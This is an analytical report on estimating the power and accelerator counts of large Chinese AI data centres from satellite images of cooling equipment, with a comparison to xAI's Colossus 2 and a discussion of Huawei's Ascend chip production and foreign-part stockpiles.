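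When there are no signs of operation, analysts estimate a building's start date with a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia, dates four buildings by adding three months for server installation to the time when each one looked structurally complete. A shortage of chips could make installation take longer, and satellite images would not show the delay.

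### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity to remove heat depends closely on features visible from above, including the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. Capacity also depends on the type of unit, so Epoch AI uses separate statistical models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans and blows air over coils filled with refrigerant. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few much larger fans, often several metres across.

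Once it has a capacity for each unit, the rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling units remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the IT equipment, so cooling capacity is somewhat larger than IT power, though smaller than the power of the whole facility.

A hypothetical building in Inner Mongolia has 30 identical cooling units on its roof. The model uses the units' fans and dimensions to estimate that each has a cooling capacity of 2 MW, for a total of 60 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 50 MW, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives a total facility power of 70 MW.

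### From megawatts to chips

The next formula converts IT power into a number of accelerators:

Chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one accelerator alone. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14. For Nvidia chips, it calculates the server overhead from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined, based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Huawei builds its servers and networks differently, so the true figure for its Ascend systems could well be higher or lower.

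Suppose the invented building contains Ascend 910C chips that draw 800 watts each, close to what Epoch AI's totals for the VNET campus imply. Then:

50,000 kW ÷ (0.8 kW × 1.74) ≈ 36,000 chips

At 0.76 H100e per chip, that is about 27,000 H100e.

The analyst still has to know that the chips are 910Cs. Sometimes the owner has said which chips it uses. More often, Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, normally assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For example, it assumes that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mixture of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation chips. For Horinger it used estimates of Huawei's sales, and for Zhangbei it assumed that Alibaba had installed Nvidia H20s.

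The table shows what the invented building would contain with three different chips. The H20 row uses the ratio of power to computing in Epoch AI's Zhangbei estimate, and the B200 row uses the ratio at Colossus 2.

| Assumed chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 50 MW | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.8 kW | 63,000 | 9,400 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.4 kW | 36,000 | 27,000 H100e |
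| Nvidia B200 | 2.1 kW | 24,000 | 60,000 H100e |

The same building could thus hold 24,000 chips or 63,000, depending on the model, and it would have more than six times as much computing capacity with the smaller number. In the United States, analysts can usually narrow this down from the owner's known purchases. In China, a company may own Huawei chips, legally bought H20s and smuggled B200s, so it is much harder to tell which chips are inside.

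### How accurate is the cooling model?

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's actual capacity could be between half and twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, including the fan speed, which an image doesn't show. The errors that Epoch AI has been able to check are much smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

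The best-documented check of the model is at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit document, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute, so the permit figure comes to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

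The model may be less accurate on new cases. Epoch AI says that the model's largest error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the range of 77% to 118% shows how well the model fits cases its makers had already seen. Epoch AI itself gives a wider range, estimating that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the invented building, that range is 36 to 70 MW, or 26,000 to 50,000 chips if they are all 910Cs.

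In the biggest known error, Epoch AI's researchers mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW. They could tell something was wrong because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. The mistake would have been much harder to catch if it had produced a believable number.

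The model does not work at all for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans on the outside, but it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

The best way to guard against all these errors is to use a second source. Epoch AI has six sources for the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, including direct reports of its power and calculations from the cooling and the chips. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

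### What is missing in China

In the United States, many of those second sources are public files. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application lists the number of generators and each one's power, and often includes blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Operators usually install enough backup for the whole site, so analysts can estimate its total power without relying on the cooling. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI sites have much less backup than they would need to keep everything running. Even in America the files are incomplete because state and local laws vary, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out.

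Such files are often unavailable for Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings as evidence for its estimates, while the entries for Horinger, Zhangbei and the VNET campus list only some combination of images, the cooling model, company disclosures and known facts about chips. The lack of permits affects forecasts most, because a permit describes buildings that don't exist yet. It also removes one of the main checks on the cooling model, so a mistake like the one at Fairwater could go uncorrected for longer. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to identify equipment and see whether a site is running, but foreign analysts can't count on getting such footage of a Chinese campus.

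Some local documents can help analysts date a building. Around 23 September 2026, a local government announced that a building at Horinger had passed its "completion acceptance filing", a step that comes before a building enters use. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, added three months for the servers, and estimated a start date in late December. The filing did not show how much power or how many chips the building would have.

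Other Chinese documents could in principle provide more information. Large projects generally need an environmental assessment and a review of their energy use. If the energy review gave expected annual consumption, analysts could use it to check their estimate of the site's power. A site that uses 438 million kilowatt-hours a year, for example, draws 50 MW on average. State-owned companies often buy servers through public tenders, which may name the chip and the quantity. But Epoch AI doesn't mention any of these documents in its entries for the three Chinese campuses, and tenders would be little help with a private company such as ByteDance.

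Companies also disclose less. Several of China's largest data-centre landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese, as Everlyn and colleagues note. VNET is listed in the United States and has described its Ulanqab campus as oriented towards large language models. Even so, Epoch AI labels as speculative its identification of ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips there.

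When analysts have no information about a building, they may have to use a figure for the surrounding area. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each Horinger building by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That would reduce the invented building from 50 MW to 38 MW. Allowing for empty racks is sensible, but an average for a district with many kinds of data centre may be quite wrong for a hall that Huawei built for its own AI chips.

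### Can a picture of a roof count chips at all?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking its spread. According to Krawec, they reasoned that the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption are all hard to determine from an image. Krawec accepts that no satellite can see a chip inside a building, but argues that analysts can still use images to check what a builder says about a site and to get a rough idea of its capacity. Krawec gives two cases in support.

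One is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026. Krawec concedes that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it's hard to think of a meaning that would fit the April image.

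The other case is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published an annotated image that gave a planned substation's capacity as 150 MW. A later image shows a second substation of roughly the same size, so Krawec inferred another 150 MW. The inference matches the figure the utility had announced months earlier, but it was not a blind test, and it relied on the utility's number for the first substation. Epoch AI's cooling calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

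In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane sent to fly over xAI's Memphis site also showed 35 gas turbines, in breach of the rules because the company had permits for 15. It began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints. Analysts can also count turbines in satellite images, and one from October 2025 shows 12.

The Ajman case shows that satellite images can be useful. This matters for China, where announcements run far ahead of construction. But Heim and Pilz's point was about computing power, and on that the record is mixed. They were too pessimistic about electricity. Epoch AI's model, published a year after they wrote, estimates the power that a building can support well enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one. An ordinary image still can't show how much power the building is drawing at a given moment. Thermal images may help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched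 in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

Their objection still holds for the type of chip, and therefore for the number. Krawec's figure of 200,000 GPUs at Memphis didn't come from the images, and the study doesn't show how it could have. At a Chinese site whose owner has disclosed nothing, the chip type comes from estimates of who bought what and when. Epoch AI tries to avoid circular reasoning by using only ownership figures that don't depend on its data-centre research. But a satellite-based chip count for such a site still depends on the sales estimates. If Epoch AI has the timing of Huawei's sales wrong, it will also have the wrong mixture of chips at Horinger, even if it has counted the fans correctly.

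## What do the estimates for the largest Chinese sites show?

Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese campuses already have more than 100,000 accelerators each: Huawei's at Horinger, one in Ulanqab owned by the data-centre landlord VNET, and Alibaba's at Zhangbei. A fourth, Huawei's at Wuhu in the eastern province of Anhui, probably does too. None of the owners has published a count to compare with these estimates.

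| Site | IT power | Assumed chip | Chips | Computing capacity | Latest satellite image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Mostly Ascend 910C | 113,000 | 81,000 H100e | August 2026 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 162,000 | 123,000 H100e | May 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 213,000 | 32,000 H100e | December 2025 |

VNET's chip count is its computing capacity divided by 0.76, the rating of a 910C. A copy of the dataset republished by Globaia (2026) lists the exact count for Zhangbei, 213,211 chips. Zhangbei has the most chips of the three sites but by far the least computing capacity.

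### Horinger, building by building

Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and satellite images show that villages were demolished to make room. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone, which had sparse cooling, and counted four buildings that looked complete, two in the western zone and two in the southern. The cooling model put the four buildings' combined IT power at 286 MW. Three of them were running by August 2026.

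The table shows what each building adds, calculated from the running totals in Epoch AI's timeline.

| Building | Zone | In operation | IT power added | Computing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | West | Late December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |
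| 6 | South | February 2028 (projection) | 135 MW | 37,000 H100e |

The first four add up to 216 MW, while the cooling model gave 286 MW. The difference is the allowance for empty racks, which reduces the 286 MW to 76% of its value, or about 217 MW. The three running buildings therefore have cooling for about 225 MW of computing equipment, of which the estimate assumes 170 MW is installed.

The rest of the calculation can be reconstructed from the published totals. Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of servers and networking. Then:

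105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.34 ≈ 82,500 H100e

The first term is for the 910Cs and the second for the older 910Bs. The result is within rounding of the published 81,000.

The calculation includes 910Bs because of the four-month lag between sale and operation. Chips running in Building 1 in June 2025 must have been sold by about February, when Huawei was still selling both models. Buildings 4 and 5 would have received chips sold by January and April 2026, respectively, and the estimate assumes they contain only 910Cs.

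Few of these inputs are things that anyone has seen.

| Input | Basis | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of cooling units | Visible in images | The error carries through to power and chips |
| Three buildings running | Moving fans at all three; water vapour at one; parked cars at another | Without Building 5, the total falls by half |
| 286 MW of IT power | Cooling model | Chips change in proportion |
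| 76% of racks in use | Reported average for the whole district | Full halls would hold 150,000 chips, or 107,000 H100e |
| Four months from sale to operation | Assumption | With only 910Cs, Building 1 would gain about 1,000 H100e |
| 0.76 H100e per 910C | Huawei's disclosures | At the highest rating in use, the site gains about 5,000 H100e |

The lag and the chip rating make little difference. Building 5 matters much more because it provides about half of the running total. Cottier and Bye describe the buildings in each zone as nearly identical, yet the timeline lists Building 5 at almost twice the power of neighbouring Building 4. Building 5 may have more cooling equipment, but if it were like its neighbour, the campus would have about 63,000 H100e instead of 81,000. The timeline also counts Building 5's full share of chips from 18 August, when an image showed its fans moving, although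 fans can run while a building is still being filled with chips.

The published 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If all of the uncertainty were in the number of chips, the interval would run from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 chips. Horinger is thus more likely than not to have over 100,000 chips, but it could well have fewer.

### What Horinger might have by 2028

Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e and 351 MW for February 2028. The top of the current interval is also 141,000, but this is a coincidence. Most of the growth comes from Building 6, the only new building under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI estimated its opening date by averaging the construction times of earlier buildings at Horinger (about two years) and a similar one at Wuhu (550 days).

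The projection for Building 6 starts from a reported number of chips, whereas the current total starts from cooling equipment. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes the 950DT model and again allows for empty racks, which gives 76,000 chips, or about 38,000 H100e. This is close to what the timeline adds.

The campus would need twice its current power for about 75% more computing capacity, because the 950DT has a lower peak speed than the 910C and evidently needs more electricity. The projection implies about 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's reported plan would need about 280 MW of IT power, compared with about 240 MW at the 1.5 kW per chip used in Horinger's existing buildings.

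The campus could grow faster than this. One report mentions as many as 50 buildings in a second phase, but nobody has confirmed it. Work on Building 3 in the western zone had not started by August.

### VNET's campus in Ulanqab

The VNET campus is probably the largest of the three by computing capacity, but there is less evidence for it. Epoch AI had four high-resolution images of the campus, compared with seven of Horinger, and relied on its three-month rule of thumb to estimate when buildings started operating. Under that rule, four buildings were running by December 2025.

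VNET's lead over Horinger is mostly due to different assumptions. VNET's entry mentions no allowance for empty racks, and without one, the running buildings at Horinger would have about 225 MW, close to VNET's 221 MW. If the 76% figure applied at VNET too, the campus would have about 123,000 chips and 93,000 H100e, only 15% more computing than Horinger. The remaining gap comes from the power assumed per 910C, which is about 1.4 kW at VNET and nearly 1.6 kW in the newer Horinger buildings.

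Sources also conflict on when the site opened. Xinhua's *Inside China's ‘unlikely’ AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab base has been in operation since October 2024. But satellite images from February 2025 show five buildings on the campus, none with a finished roof. Xinhua may be describing another VNET facility in the city, or the company may be using "operation" loosely.

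The user's identity is a guess. Xinhua names ByteDance among the companies that have moved into Ulanqab's high-tech zone. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that VNET and its competitor GDS together won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. These facts make ByteDance a plausible tenant, but Alibaba is plausible too, and the zone has an "Alibaba Boulevard".

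Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. The ratio of computing to power hardly changes from today's, so Epoch AI is in effect assuming that the new buildings will be filled with about 350,000 910Cs, though by then Huawei should be selling mainly newer chips. If the new buildings instead had as much computing per megawatt as Building 6 at Horinger, the campus would have about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI's two projections therefore rest on different assumptions about what Huawei will be selling in 2027.

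### The same power, with a different chip

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same estimated IT power, 170 and 169 MW, but Horinger's estimated computing capacity is 2.5 times Zhangbei's. The difference comes from assumptions about the chips, not from anything visible in the images. Epoch AI assumed that Alibaba had filled Zhangbei with H20s, while Huawei would naturally use its own chips at Horinger.

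The next table changes the chips but keeps the power the same. The number of 910Cs at Zhangbei is given as a range because the power figures used for Horinger and VNET differ.

| Site | Published estimate | With the other chip |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 113,000 chips, mostly 910C; 81,000 H100e | 214,000 H20s; 32,000 H100e |
| VNET Ulanqab | 162,000 910Cs; 123,000 H100e | 279,000 H20s; 42,000 H100e |
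| Zhangbei | 213,000 H20s; 32,000 H100e | 108,000 to 124,000 910Cs; 82,000 to 94,000 H100e |

The exchange is hypothetical for Horinger, because Huawei is very unlikely to fill its flagship campus with Nvidia chips, but it is a real possibility for the other two sites. If ByteDance or Alibaba rents the VNET campus, the tenant could have installed H20s, which would move the site from first place to well behind Horinger. Alibaba could have installed some of its own accelerators at Zhangbei. The order of the three sites by computing capacity therefore depends on purchases that neither company has disclosed. All three have more than 100,000 chips in either column, so the chip count is less sensitive to the choice of chip than the computing capacity is.

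It is also unclear how much of Zhangbei is running. The estimate covers six buildings, but the September 2025 image showed finished cooling on only three. Epoch AI inferred that these three were operating because power and cooling seemed to be in place. In the last image, from December 2025, snow covered the chillers on Buildings 4 and 5, and construction equipment was still around Building 6. The timeline nevertheless counts all three as complete from 3 January 2026, which doubles the site's capacity. The snow isn't strong evidence that Buildings 4 and 5 were idle, because a data centre on a cold plateau may need few of its chillers in midwinter. But the January completion date was an expectation, and no later image has confirmed it.

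### Wuhu, and the sites that may be missing

Cottier and Bye searched for AI data centres across China's main hubs and looked closely at several of the largest. They concluded that only VNET's campus and Huawei's Wuhu campus were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Wuhu has at least 81,000 H100e and uses only 910C chips, it has at least 107,000 of those chips.

Huawei's statements about Wuhu concern the design. In September 2026, it presented a four-level data centre there, with cooling, computing equipment, power supply and backup power stacked vertically. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила четырёхуровневый 3D-ЦОД в качестве эталона для ИИ-кластеров* (2026), the company says the architecture suits supernode clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. That figure fits the outside estimate, but it isn't a count of installed accelerators. The design could also make later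 sites harder to assess, because placing backup generators inside the building would hide one of the outward signs of a data centre.

An article by Gizmochina (2025) would add a fifth site to the list, but its account appears to be wrong. It describes Huawei's system at Gui'an, in the southwest, as 432 supernodes of 384 chips each, forming a cluster of 160,000 cards that had run without major incident for more than two years. The chip count is consistent (432 × 384 = 165,888), but Huawei was still moving from the 910B to the 910C in early 2025, so it can't have had 160,000 of the newer chips running since 2023. The article probably confuses the largest cluster the design allows with the one Huawei had built. A cluster of that size would also have about 120,000 H100e, and it would be odd for Cottier and Bye to have missed it or ranked it below Horinger.

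Outsiders can more easily miss a site whose owner keeps the location secret. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has switched on part of its planned 1 GW data centre without saying where it is. Analysts can't buy a satellite image of a site without knowing where it is, so "the largest Chinese sites" means only the largest that outsiders have found.

### Were there enough chips?

A site estimate must be wrong if it exceeds the number of chips the manufacturer had sold. Epoch AI separately estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger accounts for 11% of the stock available for installation by August, which they consider plausible.

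The estimates are harder to reconcile with Huawei's sales when the other sites are included. VNET's 162,000 chips would be another 18% of the March total. With at least 107,000 at Wuhu, three campuses would have about 40% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold. That isn't impossible, since two of the three are Huawei's own. But Huawei also supplies telecom operators, local governments and many smaller computing centres, so the true counts are unlikely to be much higher than the three estimates.

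The timing at VNET is the most doubtful part. If four months passed between sale and operation there as well, Huawei must have sold the chips by the end of July 2025 for them to be running on 1 December. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs at 653,000. At an even pace, Huawei would have made about 380,000 by the end of July, and VNET's campus would have taken more than 40% of them. That share would be higher if production rose during the year, though any 910Cs sold before 2025 would bring it down. It seems more likely that the halls filled up later than the timeline assumes, or that they contain other chips. By late 2026, supply would be much less of an obstacle.

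### What other figures can check

Local electricity statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on chip sales. Xinhua reports that Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and should use about 9 billion in 2026, which equals a steady draw of just over 1,000 MW. If VNET's equipment draws 60 to 80% of its 221 MW on average, and cooling and other losses add another 20 to 40%, the campus would use between 1.4 and 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is 15 to 24% of the industry's 2026 total, a believable share for one of the city's largest data centres. This supports the power estimate but doesn't show whether the chips are 910Cs or H20s.

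Inner Mongolia's official total for computing capacity is a tighter constraint. Xinhua reported 363,000 petaflops for August 2026, nearly four times the total less than two years earlier, but didn't specify the number format. If the total is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 367,000 H100e, and the estimates for Horinger and VNET add up to 56% of it. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 183,000 H100e, less than the 204,000 estimated for those two sites. So either the total is for 16-bit arithmetic, or it leaves out some private chips, or at least one of the site estimates is too high.

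Envision promises a million petaflops for its new building in Ulanqab, almost three times the official figure for all of Inner Mongolia in the month the building opened. Either the official statistics omitted the building or it was mostly empty at the time.

Epoch AI's cost estimates can't serve as another check. They come to about $38 million per megawatt of IT power at Horinger, VNET, Zhangbei and Colossus 2 alike, so they appear to be the power estimates multiplied by a standard price. Actual costs in China may be quite different.

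### More than 100,000 chips, but in one cluster?

No single building at Horinger, VNET or Zhangbei has 100,000 chips, so a cluster of that size at any of these sites would have to connect several buildings. The largest building at Horinger, Building 5, would have about 53,000 chips. Two of VNET's buildings together have about 96,000, and Zhangbei averages 36,000 per building.

To run a cluster of 100,000 chips at Horinger, Huawei would also have to connect two zones. The southern zone has about 83,000 of the estimated chips and the western zone about 30,000. If Huawei runs them as separate networks, the campus has no cluster of that size, even though its total is above 100,000. Huawei's documents and VNET's description of its campus both mention training, which is some evidence that the sites are equipped for large jobs. But neither company has described a job that used its whole site, and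 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that an operator may divide a data centre among users or run many workloads in parallel.

### Beside Colossus 2

When Cottier and Bye compared the two sites, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger, because it had about 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip was about 3.5 times as fast. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2, 1.475 million H100e, raises the ratio to 18.

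The SpaceX figures are more certain than the Horinger ones. SpaceX reported its power and chip numbers in a stock-market filing, which lists two groups of about 110,000 accelerators and then at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI found that the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines were large enough to support them. At Horinger, both the power and the number of chips are estimates. The original ratio of 14 ranges from 8 to 31 across Horinger's 90% interval, so the gap is large even at the low end.

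Colossus 2 has about 12 times the estimated capacity of VNET's Horinger campus, if that campus is full of 910Cs. The gap between the largest US and Chinese sites may be narrower, because Horinger may not be China's largest.

The gap can also be measured in years. Epoch AI's list of record holders begins with a Google site at Papillion, Nebraska, which had 80,000 H100e in August 2024. Horinger reached that level two years later. VNET's 123,000 H100e in December 2025, if correct, would have been a world record in the autumn of 2024, so that campus was a little over a year behind. Because the record has doubled every seven months, the gap in computing power grows even when a site stays the same number of years behind.

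Horinger is unlikely to catch up with Colossus 2 soon. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million H100e in early 2027. Even if it then stopped growing for a year, it would still have 13 times Horinger's projected capacity in February 2028. VNET's campus could come closer, with between a fifth and a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity by late 2027, depending on whether its new buildings get 910Cs or newer chips.

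## How many AI chips does China make?

The chip counts for Horinger and the other big campuses can be right only if Huawei had that many accelerators to sell. The research firm IDC estimates that Huawei shipped about 812,000 in 2025 and that all Chinese designers together shipped 1.65 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Huawei's total is about four times the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000, perhaps because many of Huawei's chips contained foreign dies and memory.

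### From wafer to finished chip

A contract manufacturer, or foundry, prints processor dies on round silicon wafers. Defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that work is called the yield. A packaging company then mounts the good dies and the HBM on a base that wires them together, and some of these packages fail too. An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, so:

Finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

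In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month of chips of the 7-nanometre generation and better by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called the estimate conservative. Nvidia last used the 7-nanometre generation for the A100, released in 2020. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it would need to catch up, and Huawei's phone processors are made on the same production lines as its AI chips, which leaves less capacity for the AI chips.

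Yield falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered at random, the share of good dies is e^(−defect density × die area). In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. For the 910C's dies, at about 665 square millimetres, the formula gives 18%. SMIC's real yield could be much higher, because the 70% is an assumption and designers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.

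Suppose SMIC sets aside 10,000 wafers a month for the 910C, less than a quarter of its estimated capacity at the end of 2025. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

| Step | Assumption | Annual result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 a month | 120,000 |
| Dies printed | 80 per wafer | 9.6 million |
| Good dies | 18% yield | 1.7 million |
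| Pairs of good dies | Two dies per chip | 860,000 |
| Finished chips, with enough memory | 80% packaging yield | 690,000 |

Packaging all 860,000 pairs would take 6.9 million stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 packages, of which 200,000 would work, and about 70% of the good dies would go into storage. Because memory would be the limit, doubling SMIC's yield would add no finished chips, while another million stacks of HBM would add 100,000.

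SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the wafers. It writes that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even with no defects. It probably meant millions a year, which fits the assumptions in the table.

Huawei has made the next generation easier to manufacture. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. On the same assumptions, a wafer holds about 143 of these dies, and 35% of them work. That is enough for 25 chips, compared with seven 910Cs. The real gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process that could have more defects.

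### Why the counts for Huawei differ

Epoch AI has collected counts from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, the Chinese news site 36Kr, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the Commerce Department. The table also includes IDC's total.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 910B; 50,000 910C | 152,000 910B; 653,000 910C |
| Bernstein | 450,000 910B | 350,000 910B; 350,000 910C |
| 36Kr | About 400,000 910B | |
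| Financial Times | 200,000 910B | |
| Bloomberg | | About 300,000 910C |
| IDC | | 812,000 Ascends in all |
| Commerce Department | | At most 200,000 Ascends in all |
| Epoch AI's own estimate | 400,000 910B; 50,000 910C | 200,000 910B; 600,000 910C |

A speech by a Huawei executive suggests that the Financial Times figure for 2024 is too low. In the speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Tao Jingwen said that Huawei had deployed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province by August 2025, with 75.8 exaflops of computing power. That is 318 trillion operations per second per card, almost exactly the usual 16-bit rating of the 910B, so most of the cards were probably 910Bs. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 of these in 2024 and continued at SemiAnalysis's pace for 2025, about 300,000 would have existed by August, and nearly 80% of them would have been in Guizhou. If it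 had sold 400,000 in 2024, Guizhou's share would have been 48%, which is more believable. However, some of the cards may date from before 2024, and the count comes from Huawei itself.

Most estimates of the 2025 total are fairly close, with SemiAnalysis at 805,000 chips, IDC at 812,000 and Bernstein at 700,000. Bloomberg's figure covers only the 910C, so it isn't directly comparable. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein disagree mainly about the mix of models, which affects computing capacity more than the chip count. Bernstein's chip count is 13% lower than SemiAnalysis's, but its estimate implies 30% less computing capacity, 385,000 H100e compared with about 550,000.

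SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs is about double Bernstein's and Bloomberg's. There is no evidence that anyone mistook dies for chips, though that would produce an error of this size. Epoch AI prefers the SemiAnalysis figure because it is much more detailed, while the others are known only from news reports.

### The 200,000 figure and the stockpiles

The Commerce Department's number comes from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's testimony to Congress on 12 June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports it as the number of chips Huawei could make that year. A news report by Colaco quotes Kessler as saying that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Sales can differ from production capacity, since Huawei could use stored foreign parts to sell more chips than its Chinese suppliers could support.

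SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. A 910B uses one of these dies, so the chips SemiAnalysis counts for 2024 and 2025 would together have required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The TSMC stockpile could therefore have supplied every Ascend in both years.

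CFR considers it possible that TSMC made the vast majority of Huawei's 910-series dies, or even all of them, partly because the newer 950 has a lower peak speed than the 910C. A smaller die would also explain the lower speed, since it reduces both speed and manufacturing losses. SemiAnalysis instead counts dies from both TSMC and SMIC, and expected the stock of TSMC dies to last until about the middle of 2026.

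Huawei also had foreign memory. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on advanced HBM, with full compliance required by the end of the month. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in those few weeks, out of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Including stacks that came by other routes, China acquired about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

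These stockpiles are large enough to explain the gap between Kessler's figure and the higher estimates, if Kessler meant only chips made entirely from Chinese parts. But he didn't say he was leaving out chips with foreign parts, and SemiAnalysis, which believed SMIC could make dies for well over 200,000 chips, called his number "significantly off the mark". The higher figures are more useful for estimating what is in China's data centres, because a chip with a Taiwanese die does the same work as one with a Chinese die.

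### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It calculates this by adding up the memory available for each Ascend model.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile of foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
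| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI estimates how many 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026 from the memory left in its stockpile. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million, and had used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000, assuming that smuggled memory had replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It infers the amount of smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result highly speculative. Its separate estimate of cumulative sales implies that Huawei sold about 250,000 910Cs in the first quarter of 2026 alone, well over half of the 430,000 it could make that year by this estimate.

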